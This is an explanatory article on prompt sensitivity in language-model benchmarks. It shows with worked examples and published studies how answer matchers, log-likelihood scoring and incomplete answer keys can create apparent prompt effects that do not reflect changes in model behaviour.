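# Prompt sensitivity in language model evaluations: telling answer-matching artifacts from real changes in behaviour

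## What is prompt sensitivity, and how does a free-text answer become a score?

Prompt sensitivity is the variation in a language model's measured answers or scores when the same task is worded or formatted differently. It matters most for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Researchers commonly write one prompt per benchmark, run every model on it and publish one score per model. If another wording with the same meaning would have produced a different score, the published score depends partly on the choice of wording, which nobody meant to test.

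A model is answering a multiple-choice question whose correct option is B. Under one wording of the prompt it replies "B", and under another it replies "I'd go with the second option". A person would read both replies as the same choice, but a program that accepts only a single letter marks the first correct and the second wrong. Across a hundred such questions, the second wording would seem to have greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

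The case is invented, but Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a real one much like it. The Stanford group was running MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on many models with a standard prompt. Anthropic's Claude 3 answered in complete sentences where the test required one letter, so the group added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter" for that model. As a result, Claude 3's prompt was no longer quite the same as the other models' prompt.

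### From question to score

The path from a question to a published number runs through six stages: task, prompt variant, response, matcher, label and aggregate score.

A task is a list of items, each with a question $x_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$. A prompt variant $v$ is one of several ways of putting those questions to the model that are all meant to ask for the same thing. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) calls two prompts "intent-aligned" if they are designed with the same underlying goal or meaning, whatever their wording, template or spelling errors. How broadly to apply this definition is a matter of judgement. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 250 million model predictions, varies the phrasing, the option labels, the separators between options, the order of the options, and whether the prompt includes five worked examples or none. Together,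 these choices give more than 6,500 versions of each question. Swapping a comma for a semicolon clearly doesn't change the question, but adding five worked examples also shows the model what an answer should look like.

The model $M$ turns the prompt into a response, usually free text. An answer matcher $g$, also called a parser, maps that text to a label, which may be an option or a correct/incorrect mark. Averaging over the $n$ items gives the accuracy for that variant:

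$$\mathrm{Acc}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,g(M(v(x_i))) = y_i\,\big]$$

The bracket is 1 when the label equals the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Habba and colleagues define accuracy almost the same way, but their formula omits $g$ and compares the model's output directly with the correct answer. Their experiment did use a $g$, which chose the option closest in meaning to the response. Omitting it from the formula is harmless as notation, but makes it easy to forget that software interprets the response before it is scored.

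If the matcher cannot recover an answer, the response is invalid. The rules for scoring such cases vary, even within one tool. One example is Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a response that lacks the required answer pattern counts as incorrect and stays in the average. A response such as "I'd go with the second option" can therefore lower the score even if the second option is correct. But if Inspect uses a second model as grader and cannot read the grader's verdict, the item is dropped from the average.

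### The main matchers

Exact matching accepts a response only if it equals an allowed string after any normalisation stated in advance. NVIDIA's *Scoring*, the documentation for a model evaluation toolkit, describes a version that ignores case, punctuation, surrounding spaces and articles, so " Paris. " matches "paris" but "It's Paris" does not.

A substring search checks only whether the correct answer occurs somewhere in the response. If the correct answer is "Canberra", it accepts both "The capital is Canberra" and the wrong answer "Sydney, not Canberra". A matcher's name doesn't always describe its rule. For example, the function called "fuzzy_match" in NVIDIA's toolkit is a substring search on normalised text.

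Evaluators use regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, to extract answers from longer responses. A typical one looks for "Answer:" followed by a letter from A to D. It extracts B from a paragraph of reasoning that ends with "Answer: B", but finds no answer in "I'd go with the second option". According to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, Inspect marks such a response incorrect and records the reason as "invalid_response_format", which helps evaluators work out later why a score fell.

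Edit similarity gives misspelled answers partial credit. It is based on the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Dividing this distance by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. "Canbera" is one edit from the eight-letter "Canberra", so it scores 0.875. A common form is Average Normalized Levenshtein Similarity, which keeps the similarity if it is at least 0.5 and otherwise gives 0, according to PyPI's *ANLS*. *ANLS* (2024), a paper on scoring document-reading systems, describes it as the typical metric for generative models on such tasks, where a typo should lose fewer points than a wrong answer. However, a wrong answer can still pass the threshold. "Austria" is two edits from "Australia" and scores 0.78.

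Unlike edit similarity, which compares characters, word-overlap F1 compares words. Precision is the share of the response's words that occur in the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the response, and F1 is their harmonic mean. If the reference is "Neil Armstrong", the wrong answer "Louis Armstrong" has precision and recall of one half and an F1 of 0.5. The correct answer "The first person to walk on the Moon was Neil Armstrong" has perfect recall, but its extra words reduce its precision to 2/11 and its F1 to 0.31, so it scores lower than the wrong answer.

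Fuzzy matching uses substring matching, word overlap or edit similarity to assign a response to the option it most resembles. If the rule always picks the closest option, with no minimum similarity, it assigns an option even to a response that names none.

Log-likelihood scoring does not require the model to write a response. The evaluator feeds in the prompt, reads the probability that the model assigns to each option as a continuation, and takes the most probable option as the answer. The model can therefore get credit for an answer it would not have written. In a made-up example from Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the model would have written "Zygote", which is not one of the options, but it is scored as correct because the right letter has the highest probability of the four. The evaluator must also choose whether to compare the probabilities of the letters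 alone or of the full answer texts.

Hugging Face ran three existing implementations of MMLU on the same models. LLaMA-65B scored 0.636 when the code compared the probabilities of the answer letters, 0.637 when the model had to generate the letter, and 0.488 when the code compared the probabilities of full answers. Falcon-40B scored 0.558, 0.571 and 0.527, so it was behind LLaMA-65B on the first two implementations and ahead on the third. The prompts also differed slightly (one lacked the line naming the subject, for instance), so the scoring method may not explain the whole gap.

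An LLM judge is a language model that decides which answer a response gives, or whether the response is correct. It is typically given the question, the reference answer and the response. If it also has the list of options, it can work out that "the second option" means B. Using a judge does not entirely remove pattern matching, because the verdict is also text, and Inspect uses a regular expression to extract the grade from it.

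### Measuring sensitivity

The simplest summary of the variants' scores is the range, the highest score minus the lowest. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "spread". It depends only on the two most extreme variants and tends to grow as more are tried. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. The standard deviation uses every variant's score, so one bad prompt affects it less.

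People who read leaderboards may care less about the scores than about the order of the models. For that, one ranks the $K$ models under each of two variants and computes Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{k} d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)},$$

where $d_k$ is the number of places model $k$ moves. Identical rankings give 1 and a full reversal gives −1. With four models, a single swap of neighbours gives 0.8, so small sets of models make for jumpy correlations. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, average $\rho$ over all pairs of variants.

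All of these start from average scores, and an average can hide a good deal. Here are four items under two wordings:

| Item | Correct option | Answer, wording 1 | Answer, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | C | C | B |
| 3 | B | D | B |
| 4 | D | A | C |

Accuracy is 50% under both wordings, so its range and standard deviation are both zero, even though the answer changed on three of the four items. The share of items whose answer flips is therefore worth reporting separately, along with whether it counts changed answers (75% here) or changed marks (50%). The two figures differ because of item 4, where the model moved from one wrong option to another. Chatterjee and colleagues object that accuracy-based measures cannot distinguish a model that repeats one mistake from a model that makes a new mistake under every wording.

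Their own index, POSIX, avoids answer keys and matchers altogether. It measures how much the log-probability of the response to one prompt variant changes when another variant replaces the prompt, then averages the size of that change over all pairs, adjusting for length. Because it measures changes in probability rather than changes in answers, the index can register sensitivity even when the model writes the same string every time. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) proposes a newer measure, based on how parts of the input jointly affect a model's output, and applies it to 50 open models.

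### The early findings and how they were scored

Sclar and colleagues made prompt formatting a common concern. On 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they kept the instructions and worked examples fixed and varied only formatting, such as capitals, spacing, separators and the style of option labels. Accuracy on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. The typical effect was much smaller, with a median spread of 7.5 points over ten random formats.

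By default, they ranked the valid options by log-likelihood. Their alternative was exact prefix matching, which requires the output to begin with the expected answer once case and spacing are normalised. They had to use prefix matching for GPT-3.5 because they could not get its full probabilities, and they found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. For the models they scored both ways, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points under prefix matching, depending on the model.

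They suggest that part of the increase comes from outputs that match no valid option. Across tasks and formats, accuracy correlated with the share of outputs that matched any valid option, with coefficients of 0.64 to 0.76 for the LLaMA-2 models and above 0.93 for the Falcon models. Among the outputs that don't match, prefix matching cannot distinguish gibberish from a sensible answer that begins with the wrong word.

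One pair of prompt formats appears in both of the paper's lists of striking examples. The task was to classify stereotypes, and the formats differed only in whether colons followed "passage" and "answer". Under log-likelihood ranking, accuracy was 0.043 with the colons and 0.826 without them. Under prefix matching, it was 0.612 with the colons and 0.332 without them. These are hand-picked extremes, but they show that which format is better can depend on how the outputs are scored.

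In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues studied the wording of prompts rather than their formatting. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase task instructions, removed the bad paraphrases by hand (about 10% for one benchmark and 16% for another), and tested 20 models on 39 tasks, about 6.5 million instances in all. Tiny edits had large effects that did not carry over between models. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in "Write a word that excludes the letter…" raised Flan-T5-XL's score from 0.19 to 0.81 but lowered the smaller Flan-T5-large's from 0.54 to 0.12. Model rankings also changed with the wording. On ten simple language tasks from the LMENTRY benchmark, Kendall's W was between 0.27 and 0.54, where 1 means every prompt ranks the models alike and a value near 0 means the rankings have nothing in common.

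They concluded that very little can be learned about a model from a single prompt, and called for evaluation on many prompts, with a summary score that suits the purpose. They recommended the best score for a developer who will settle on one prompt, and the average for a claim about robustness. They scored LMENTRY with the benchmark's official script. For the tasks from BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark, they used exact string matching, which they call "somewhat strict" but fair and straightforward.

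*When Punctuation Matters*, a later paper by Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, compares four methods for reducing format sensitivity across 52 tasks. But a 76-point spread or a reshuffled ranking does not by itself show where in the chain the change occurred. In terms of the accuracy formula, the new wording $v$ may have led the model $M$ to choose a different answer, which is a real behavioural effect. Or $M$ may have made the same choice in other words and the matcher $g$ misread it, which is a scoring artifact. Hua and colleagues argue that much of the sensitivity reported in the literature is artifact.

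## How can a matcher create a prompt effect when the model's choice has not changed?

Suppose a model chooses option X in a share $q$ of its responses. The matcher reports X for a share $s$ of the responses that choose it (its sensitivity, in the statistical sense) and wrongly reports X for a share $f$ of the responses that choose something else. The measured share of X is then

$$m = s\,q + f\,(1-q).$$

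The first term counts the choices of X that the matcher correctly identifies, and the second counts other choices that it wrongly labels as X. A perfect matcher has $s=1$ and $f=0$, so $m=q$.

Let the model choose X 60% of the time under two wordings. The replies to wording 1 are easy to read, with $s=0.95$ and $f=0.05$. The replies to wording 2 are harder, with $s=0.70$ and $f=0.20$. Then

$$m_1 = 0.95\times0.60 + 0.05\times0.40 = 0.59,$$
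$$m_2 = 0.70\times0.60 + 0.20\times0.40 = 0.50.$$

A study would report that wording 2 makes X nine points less popular, though the model chose X equally often under both. Collecting more data makes this worse, because the two measured shares do differ. With 100 responses per wording, the gap is about 1.3 standard errors and might be mistaken for noise. With 1,000, it is about four standard errors and would be significant on any test.

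The same matcher can have different error rates for two wordings of a prompt, because $s$ and $f$ are averages over the replies the model writes, and the wording changes the mix of replies. For example, a matcher might read every bare letter correctly but catch only 60% of the X's that come in full sentences. Its sensitivity is then 0.96 for a wording that gets 90% bare letters and 0.68 for one that gets 20%.

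### What equal and unequal errors do

When $s$ and $f$ are the same under both wordings, subtracting one measured share from the other gives

$$m_1 - m_2 = (s-f)(q_1-q_2).$$

With $s=0.70$ and $f=0.20$, a true difference of 20 points is measured as 10 points. Error rates that are the same for both prompts therefore make a model look less sensitive to wording than it is. They cannot create a difference where none exists, and they reverse one only if $f$ exceeds $s$, which would require a very bad matcher.

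When the error rates differ, two more terms appear:

$$m_1 - m_2 = (s_1-f_1)(q_1-q_2) + (s_1-s_2)\,q_2 + (f_1-f_2)(1-q_2).$$

The first term is the real behavioural effect, shrunk as before. The other two are the scoring artifact, and they remain when $q_1=q_2$. Depending on their size, they can create, hide or reverse an effect. The table uses the error rates from the example above, and wording 1 has a true share of 60% and a measured share of 59% throughout.

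| True share, wording 2 | Measured share, wording 2 | True change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | none | −9 points |
| 78% | 59% | +18 points | none |
| 70% | 55% | +10 points | −4 points |

The direction of the artifact also depends on how often the model chooses X. With these error rates, the two wordings give the same measured share when the true share is 37.5%. When the true share is lower, wording 2 gives the higher measured share. For example, a model that chooses X 10% of the time under both wordings would have a measured share of 14% under wording 1 and 25% under wording 2. The same change of wording could therefore seem to discourage X in one model and encourage it in another, even if neither model's choices change.

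For accuracy, X is the correct answer. A very strict matcher has $f$ near zero and lowers measured accuracy by about $(1-s)q$, which affects models that are usually right the most. A very loose one has $s$ near 1 and raises measured accuracy by about $f(1-q)$, which affects models that are usually wrong the most. Mistaking one wrong option for another doesn't change the mark, so a matcher can mark more responses correctly than it extracts correctly. In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that the extraction rules of OpenCompass, an evaluation toolkit, recovered the intended answer from 74% of one set of responses but gave the right mark to 89%.

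Flip rates are less forgiving than averages. Suppose the model picks the same one of two options on every item under both wordings, and the matcher misreads a random 10% of the replies each time. The average barely moves, if at all. But the two labels disagree whenever exactly one of them is an error, which happens on $2\times0.1\times0.9 = 18\%$ of items. Equal error rates, which can only shrink a difference in averages, can thus create a sizeable flip rate. (In practice the same items tend to trip the matcher under both wordings, which brings the figure down.)

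With several options, one needs a full table of errors for each wording, known as a confusion matrix. Let $\mathbf q_v$ list the true shares of the options under wording $v$, and let the entry of $C_v$ in row $j$ and column $k$ be the share of responses choosing $k$ that the matcher labels $j$. Then

$$\mathbf m_v = C_v\,\mathbf q_v.$$

An extra row holds the invalid responses, so each column adds up to 1. Suppose the true shares of A, B and C are 50%, 30% and 20%, and that one wording gets the model to discuss the options in order before it chooses. A matcher that takes the first letter it finds might then label a fifth of the B and C choices as A:

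$$\begin{pmatrix}0.60\\0.24\\0.16\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.2&0.2\\0&0.8&0\\0&0&0.8\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.3\\0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Under a wording that yields bare letters, the same matcher would return 50%, 30% and 20%. The result looks just as it would if the model had come to prefer the first option, which is easy to believe because models do show that preference in other settings.

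### How the form of a reply changes the error rate

The length of the reply matters most, because a paragraph of reasoning may contain every candidate answer, while a one-letter reply contains only one. Prompt variants often differ in ways that affect length. For instance, the templates that Hua and colleagues wrote vary how the prompt requests a response. Yu and colleagues tested three toolkits' extraction rules, which recovered 57% to 81% of the answers when the prompt asked for a fixed closing phrase and 40% to 74% when it did not. The two sets of replies also covered different tasks and partly different models, so the missing phrase may not account for the whole drop.

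In a longer reply, the model may mention options that it rejects. If it writes "A is tempting, but it ignores the cost, so B", a rule that takes the first letter wrongly records A, while a rule that takes the last letter correctly records B. If it writes "B, because A ignores the cost", the first-letter rule is right and the last-letter rule is wrong. So when one prompt asks for the answer first and another asks for the reasoning first, either rule will misread replies to one prompt more often than replies to the other.

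One option's name can also contain another's. A search for "likely" matches "unlikely", and one for "male" matches "female". Requiring whole words fixes both of these, but "likely" still matches "very likely". Negation is harder still, because "not B" contains B as a whole word. These problems are common when the prompt asks "what would you do, and why?" but rare when its wording draws out one-word replies.

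A length limit can cut off a reply before it reaches the answer. A strict rule then finds no answer, while a last-match rule may pick up an option mentioned midway through the reasoning. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) uses a mathematics protocol that caps replies at 50 tokens (words or parts of words) and requires the answer strictly in the form `\boxed{ANSWER}`. The extraction code takes the last box in the response. Some models copied the placeholder, leaving the word "ANSWER" in the box. Taking the first box instead changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, because the copied box was almost always the only one.

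No matcher could have recovered an answer from such a reply, so the lower accuracy reflects a real change in what the model wrote. It doesn't show that the model had become worse at mathematics. The paper reports the share of replies with no box and the share with a copied placeholder in separate columns, for 36 combinations of model and prompt, because accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two failures.

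### A fuzzy matcher reads a refusal as an approval

Fuzzy matching can make things worse for free text, even though it seems like the natural remedy. Suppose the options are "approve the loan" and "do not approve the loan", and the model replies "I would not approve the loan". The evaluator lower-cases the reply, drops the full stop and picks the option with the higher similarity.

RapidFuzz, a widely used string-matching library, measures the similarity of two strings $a$ and $b$ as

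$$100\left(1 - \frac{d}{|a|+|b|}\right),$$

where $d$ is a Levenshtein distance that allows only insertions and deletions, and $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the strings. Its "ratio" function compares the full strings. Its "partial_ratio" function slides the shorter string along the longer one and returns the similarity at the best position, which sounds ideal for finding an option inside a sentence.

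The 16 characters of "approve the loan" occur unbroken in the reply, so that option gets a partial similarity of 100. "Do not approve the loan" has 23 characters, and the closest stretch of that length in the reply is "ld not approve the loan", which shares 22 characters with it in order. Turning one into the other takes one deletion and one insertion, so this option scores $100 \times (1 - 2/46) = 95.7$. The matcher therefore selects "approve the loan", the opposite of the reply's meaning.

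The second figure depends slightly on the software. The definition in py_stringmatching's *Partial Ratio* compares the shorter string only with stretches of the longer one that have the same length, which gives 95.7. RapidFuzz's source code, in Debian's *fuzz_impl.hpp*, also tries shorter pieces at the ends of the longer string. The piece "d not approve the loan" needs only one insertion, so the similarity rises to 97.8, still below the wrong option's perfect score. Requiring a minimum similarity would not help either, because a perfect score would pass any threshold.

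Comparing full strings gets this reply right, but it gets the opposite reply wrong:

| Reply | Method | "approve the loan" | "do not approve the loan" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would not approve the loan | Partial | 100 | 97.8 | Approve (wrong) |
| I would not approve the loan | Full string | 72.7 | 86.3 | Do not approve (right) |
| I would approve the loan | Partial | 100 | 87.8 | Approve (right) |
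| I would approve the loan | Full string | 80.0 | 80.9 | Do not approve (wrong) |

In the last row, turning the reply into "approve the loan" takes 8 edits over a combined length of 40 characters. Turning it into "do not approve the loan" takes 9 edits over 47 characters. The longer option scores higher by less than a point, because the formula divides by length and the extra words "I would" happen to share some characters with "do not".

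Comparing sets of words still matches the refusal to the wrong option. RapidFuzz's "token_set_ratio" gives 100 whenever all the words of one string occur in the other, so "approve the loan" again gets 100, while the option containing "not" gets 93.0.

Suppose the model refuses 60% of loans under each of two wordings. Wording 1 is an instruction to copy one of the options, and full-string matching labels every copy correctly, so the measured refusal rate is 60%. Wording 2 is a question about what the model would do, and the replies begin "I would". Full-string matching now labels every reply a refusal, which raises the measured rate to 100%. Partial matching labels the same replies approvals, which gives a rate of 0%. In the formula, with X as refusal, full-string matching has $s=f=1$ under wording 2 and partial matching has $s=f=0$.

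Partial matching fails on wording 1 as well. One option contains the other, so an exact copy of either scores 100 against both. According to the RapidFuzz documentation, the function that picks the best match returns the first element in a tie. Every reply would then count as the option the evaluator listed first, and reversing the list would reverse all the results.

### Replies with no readable answer

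When a matcher finds no answer in a reply, the evaluator has to decide how to score it. Suppose 100 four-option questions produce 80 readable replies under one wording, 64 of them correct. Counting the other 20 as wrong gives an accuracy of 64%, and dropping them gives 80%. Assigning them all to option B gives about 69%, because B is the correct option on roughly five of the 20. If another wording produces 100 readable replies, 80 of them correct, the apparent prompt effect is 16, 0 or about 11 points, respectively. Which figure is closest to the truth depends on what the 20 unreadable replies meant, though the evaluator can put bounds on the effect.

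In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open models play ten-round games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models chose A or B in each round, with or without exchanging a short message beforehand. Messages reduced the rate at which players switched choices between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%. The parser accepts a reply that consists only of A or B. Otherwise it takes the first A or B that stands alone as a word. If there is none, it records B by default and logs an error.

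Both fallbacks can mislabel replies. The default counts unreadable replies as B, so a condition with more of them would appear to shift towards B. The first-letter rule would label "A rational player would choose B" as A, because the article is a capital A standing alone. The instructions also differed slightly between the two conditions. Only the game rules in the condition with messages included the requirement that the answer be a single letter, although every prompt for a move in both conditions required this too.

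Lorè and colleagues checked the default and found that it barely affected their results. Only 41 moves were unparseable in 19,200 planned games. Their main analysis leaves out the 39 games with errors, 26 with messages and 13 without. Including those games, with the default B's, changes the estimated reduction in switching from 44.88 to 44.85 points and alters none of the 96 significance results. The error count doesn't include cases where the first-letter rule picked the wrong letter, because the rule logs no error when that happens. But the prompts insisted on one letter, so long replies were probably rare, and they are unlikely to have produced an effect of 45 points.

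Parsing errors in a game differ from grading errors in an exam in two ways. First, one misread move in the middle of an otherwise constant game adds two switches out of a possible nine, so small error rates affect a measure of switching more than they affect the share of rounds in which a model makes a given move. Second, the next round's prompt reports the recorded moves to both players, so the models respond to a history that includes the misread move, and re-scoring the stored replies afterwards cannot undo that.

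Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, scored unreadable output as zero. The task was to list a patient's current medications from a synthetic health record, which the prompt presented in one of four formats, among them raw JSON (a nested data format) and a plain-English narrative. Pator compared each list with the true one by exact string matching and computed F1 over the drug names. If the output was not a valid JSON list, its F1 was zero. The published averages and failure counts are enough to work out what dropping those replies would give:

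| Model | Format | Unparseable, of 200 | Mean F1, failures as zero | Mean F1, failures dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | Raw JSON | 33 | 0.636 | 0.761 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Narrative | 7 | 0.701 | 0.726 |
| Mistral-7B | Raw JSON | 11 | 0.725 | 0.767 |
| Mistral-7B | Narrative | 5 | 0.915 | 0.938 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Raw JSON | 0 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Narrative | 2 | 0.947 | 0.957 |
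| Llama-3.3-70B | Raw JSON | 0 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Narrative | 3 | 0.985 | 1.000 |

Mistral-7B does much better with the narrative format under either scoring method, and Llama-3.1-8B does better by a smaller margin. For Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, the scoring method changes which format comes out ahead. For the 70B model, that change depends on only three replies, because the other 197 narrative lists were perfect. Neither model's difference between formats was statistically significant in Pator's own tests.

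Scoring an unreadable list as zero is sensible for a decision about deployment, because a hospital system that receives one has no list to use. Dropping failures can bias the comparison, since they may come mainly from patients with long lists, and the format with more failures would then be scored on an easier set of patients. The column that counts failures as zero measures how useful the whole pipeline is with each format, while the column that drops them measures how well the model identifies medications when it produces a readable list.

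### Correct answers missing from the answer key

Pator's study also shows how a correct answer can fail an exact match. The prompt asked for medication names exactly as they appear in the data. In the narrative and a fourth format, a chronological timeline, a code follows each name, as in "Clopidogrel 75 MG Oral Tablet (RxNorm: 309362)". In the raw JSON and a table format, the code is in a separate field, and the answer key lists names without codes. A model that copies the code along with the name has arguably followed the instruction, but exact matching counts one wrong drug and one missing drug.

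Pator points this out and attributes to it most of the 73 wrongly listed drugs that Llama-3.3-70B produced with the timeline. The model's average was lowest with that format, at 0.874, and Pator takes this as a sign that the model struggles to work out which drugs are current from a sequence of dates. But the scores were nearly all or nothing, with 174 perfect lists and 25 zeros, and copying the codes throughout a list would explain that pattern more naturally than occasional mistakes over single drugs. Pator expects that a more lenient matcher would raise the scores without changing the ranking of formats. That may well be right for most of the models, but it needs checking for Llama-3.3-70B with the timeline.

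An incomplete answer key can create a prompt effect when one wording of the prompt elicits a listed form of the answer and another elicits an unlisted form. For example, if the key lists only "United States" and "USA", a prompt that asks for a one-word answer may elicit "America", which the matcher marks wrong.

Language models now write many answer keys, and these keys tend to leave out correct answers. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues showed models a list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged each word separately or listed all the words that fit. Qwen2.5-72B reached an F1 of 0.77 when judging and 0.48 when listing. In a deployed system with 43,227 scored items, omissions outnumbered wrong inclusions in model-written keys by about ten to one, although a language model helped to identify those errors.

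Review does little to correct the imbalance. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys and asked models to review them, the models found wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can see a wrong answer in the key but has to think of a missing one independently, so review is likely to make a key stricter.

The same problem affects programming benchmarks, where the answer key is a set of tests. Test suites written by Qwen2.5 models accepted only 19% to 42% of correct solutions to the problems in HumanEval+, a standard coding benchmark, while rejecting at least 94% of wrong ones. Most of the bad suites ran properly but checked for the wrong output. Discarding every suite that rejected a known correct solution cut the rate of false rejections to 5% or less, but also removed most of the suites. The Qwen2.5 models are older and answered in one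 pass without reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 almost closed the gap between judging and listing on the word lists, but it wrote no better tests.

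## How much benchmark prompt sensitivity disappears under a different scoring method?

Misread replies can make a prompt effect appear where there is none. In a paper at EMNLP 2025, Hua and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find out how many published effects arose that way. They put the same questions to models under 12 templates, scored the replies with both conventional methods and an LLM judge, and compared how much the scores varied across templates.

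### The same questions scored two ways

Four of the seven models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral), and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice science tests, with ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA at school level and GPQA Diamond at graduate level. The other three require free-text answers to short factual questions (SimpleQA), competition math problems (MATH), and questions about novels and film scripts (NarrativeQA). Every model used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so random sampling does not explain the differences between templates.

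GPT-4o wrote the templates by paraphrasing the original prompts. The multiple-choice templates differ in their instructions, how they label the options, and the reply format they specify. One specifies the reply "I have chosen option [choice]", while another ends with "Response:". Four of the 12 label the options with numbers instead of letters.

For conventional scoring, Hua and colleagues ranked the options by log-likelihood on multiple-choice benchmarks, used word-overlap F1 on NarrativeQA, and used a rule-based check of mathematical equivalence on MATH. SimpleQA had no conventional scorer, so it has only judge scores. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided whether each reply matched the reference answer.

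The most striking result is Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge. Under likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 (what guessing among four options would give) to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, the mean was 0.90 and the standard deviation was 0.005. Twelve scores spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.90 would have a standard deviation of only about 0.20, so the likelihood scores must have bunched towards the two ends. Likelihood scoring therefore worked on some templates and failed almost completely on others.

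Hua and colleagues also give a range of 0.17 for Gemma's judged scores, which cannot be right. The standard deviation of $n$ scores with range $R$ is smallest when one score lies at each end and all the others lie exactly halfway between, which gives

$$\mathrm{SD}_{\min} = \frac{R}{\sqrt{2n}} = \frac{0.17}{\sqrt{24}} \approx 0.035.$$

That is seven times the reported figure. Twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.005 can span at most about 0.024, so the range may be a misprint for 0.017. The standard deviation is probably correct, since a separate table gives it as 0.0046.

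The rankings of the models also became more stable. The table gives the average Spearman correlations between templates.

| Benchmark | Conventional method | Conventional | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Option likelihood | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | Option likelihood | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | Option likelihood | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
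| NarrativeQA | Word-overlap F1 | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | Rule-based equivalence | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | None | – | – | 0.81 |

Only the first two columns of figures can be compared fairly, because Hua and colleagues used likelihood scoring only on the four open models. Adding the commercial models raises the correlation largely because they are stronger. On ARC they average 0.94 to 0.96 and the open models average 0.83 to 0.90, so the commercial models almost always rank above the open ones.

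On ARC, all the remaining instability could come from Llama 3.1 and Ministral, which have close average scores (0.826 and 0.835). If these two models swapped ranks on three of the 12 templates and no other ranks changed, the average correlation would be 0.918, almost the same as the reported 0.919.

On GPQA, however, the ranking still depended heavily on the template. The average correlation was 0.50, which is lower than the 0.6 that results when the top two of four models trade places with each other and the bottom two do the same. But rank correlations ignore the size of the gaps between models, and GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a difference of two or three answers can reorder models with similar scores.

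### Option probabilities and written answers

On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the model wrote a reply for the judge but none for likelihood scoring, so both $M$ and $g$ in the accuracy formula changed. Hua and colleagues attribute the extra variation partly to rigid matching that misses correct answers worded differently, but likelihood scoring has no written reply to match. Their multiple-choice results show that option probabilities depended more on the template than written answers did, but not how a strict text matcher would have scored those written answers.

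Probabilities might be so unstable because a chat model may begin its reply with "Sure" or "Answer", so the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token can be a poor guide to the option it eventually names. In an earlier paper, *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most probable letter with the written choice for six models. For Llama-2-7B, the two differed on up to 66% of opinion-survey questions and on 51% of MMLU questions.

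They also found a prompt effect that appeared almost entirely in the first-token probabilities. One prompt showed the format with a dummy question whose answer was "C". Under that prompt, Llama-2-70B chose C about 85% of the time by the first-token method, compared with 32% when the prompt only asked it to start with a letter. Its written answers under the dummy prompt were much more evenly spread. Anyone using first-token probabilities for a survey would have reported a large shift in the model's opinions.

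*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether written answers are also steadier under small changes to the question. The researchers introduced typos, swapped words and reordered options, then measured the entropy of each model's answers, which is 0 if the answer never changes and 2 bits if it is spread evenly over four options. When the options were reordered, Gemma-7B's entropy was 0.87 if its answers were read from the first token and 0.56 if they were read from the text. Mistral-7B's was 0.52 with either method. The two methods disagreed on 57% of Gemma's answers but only 10% of Mistral's, so the extra sensitivity appeared where the first token was a poor guide to the text. Even when a trained classifier read the written answers, both models' entropy was above 0.5, which is not small.

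Hua and colleagues' results for two older models fit this pattern. For Llama-2-7B, switching to the judge reduced the standard deviation across prompts from 0.141 to 0.018 and raised mean accuracy from 0.37 to 0.56. For the first version of Mistral-7B, the standard deviation fell only from 0.039 to 0.010, and mean accuracy barely changed. Wang, Ma and colleagues had found that the first-token answer differed from the text answer on 51% of MMLU questions for that Llama model and 15% for that Mistral model. If Hua and colleagues used likelihood scoring here too, as seems likely, switching to the judge made more difference for the model whose first-token probabilities were less informative about its text answers.

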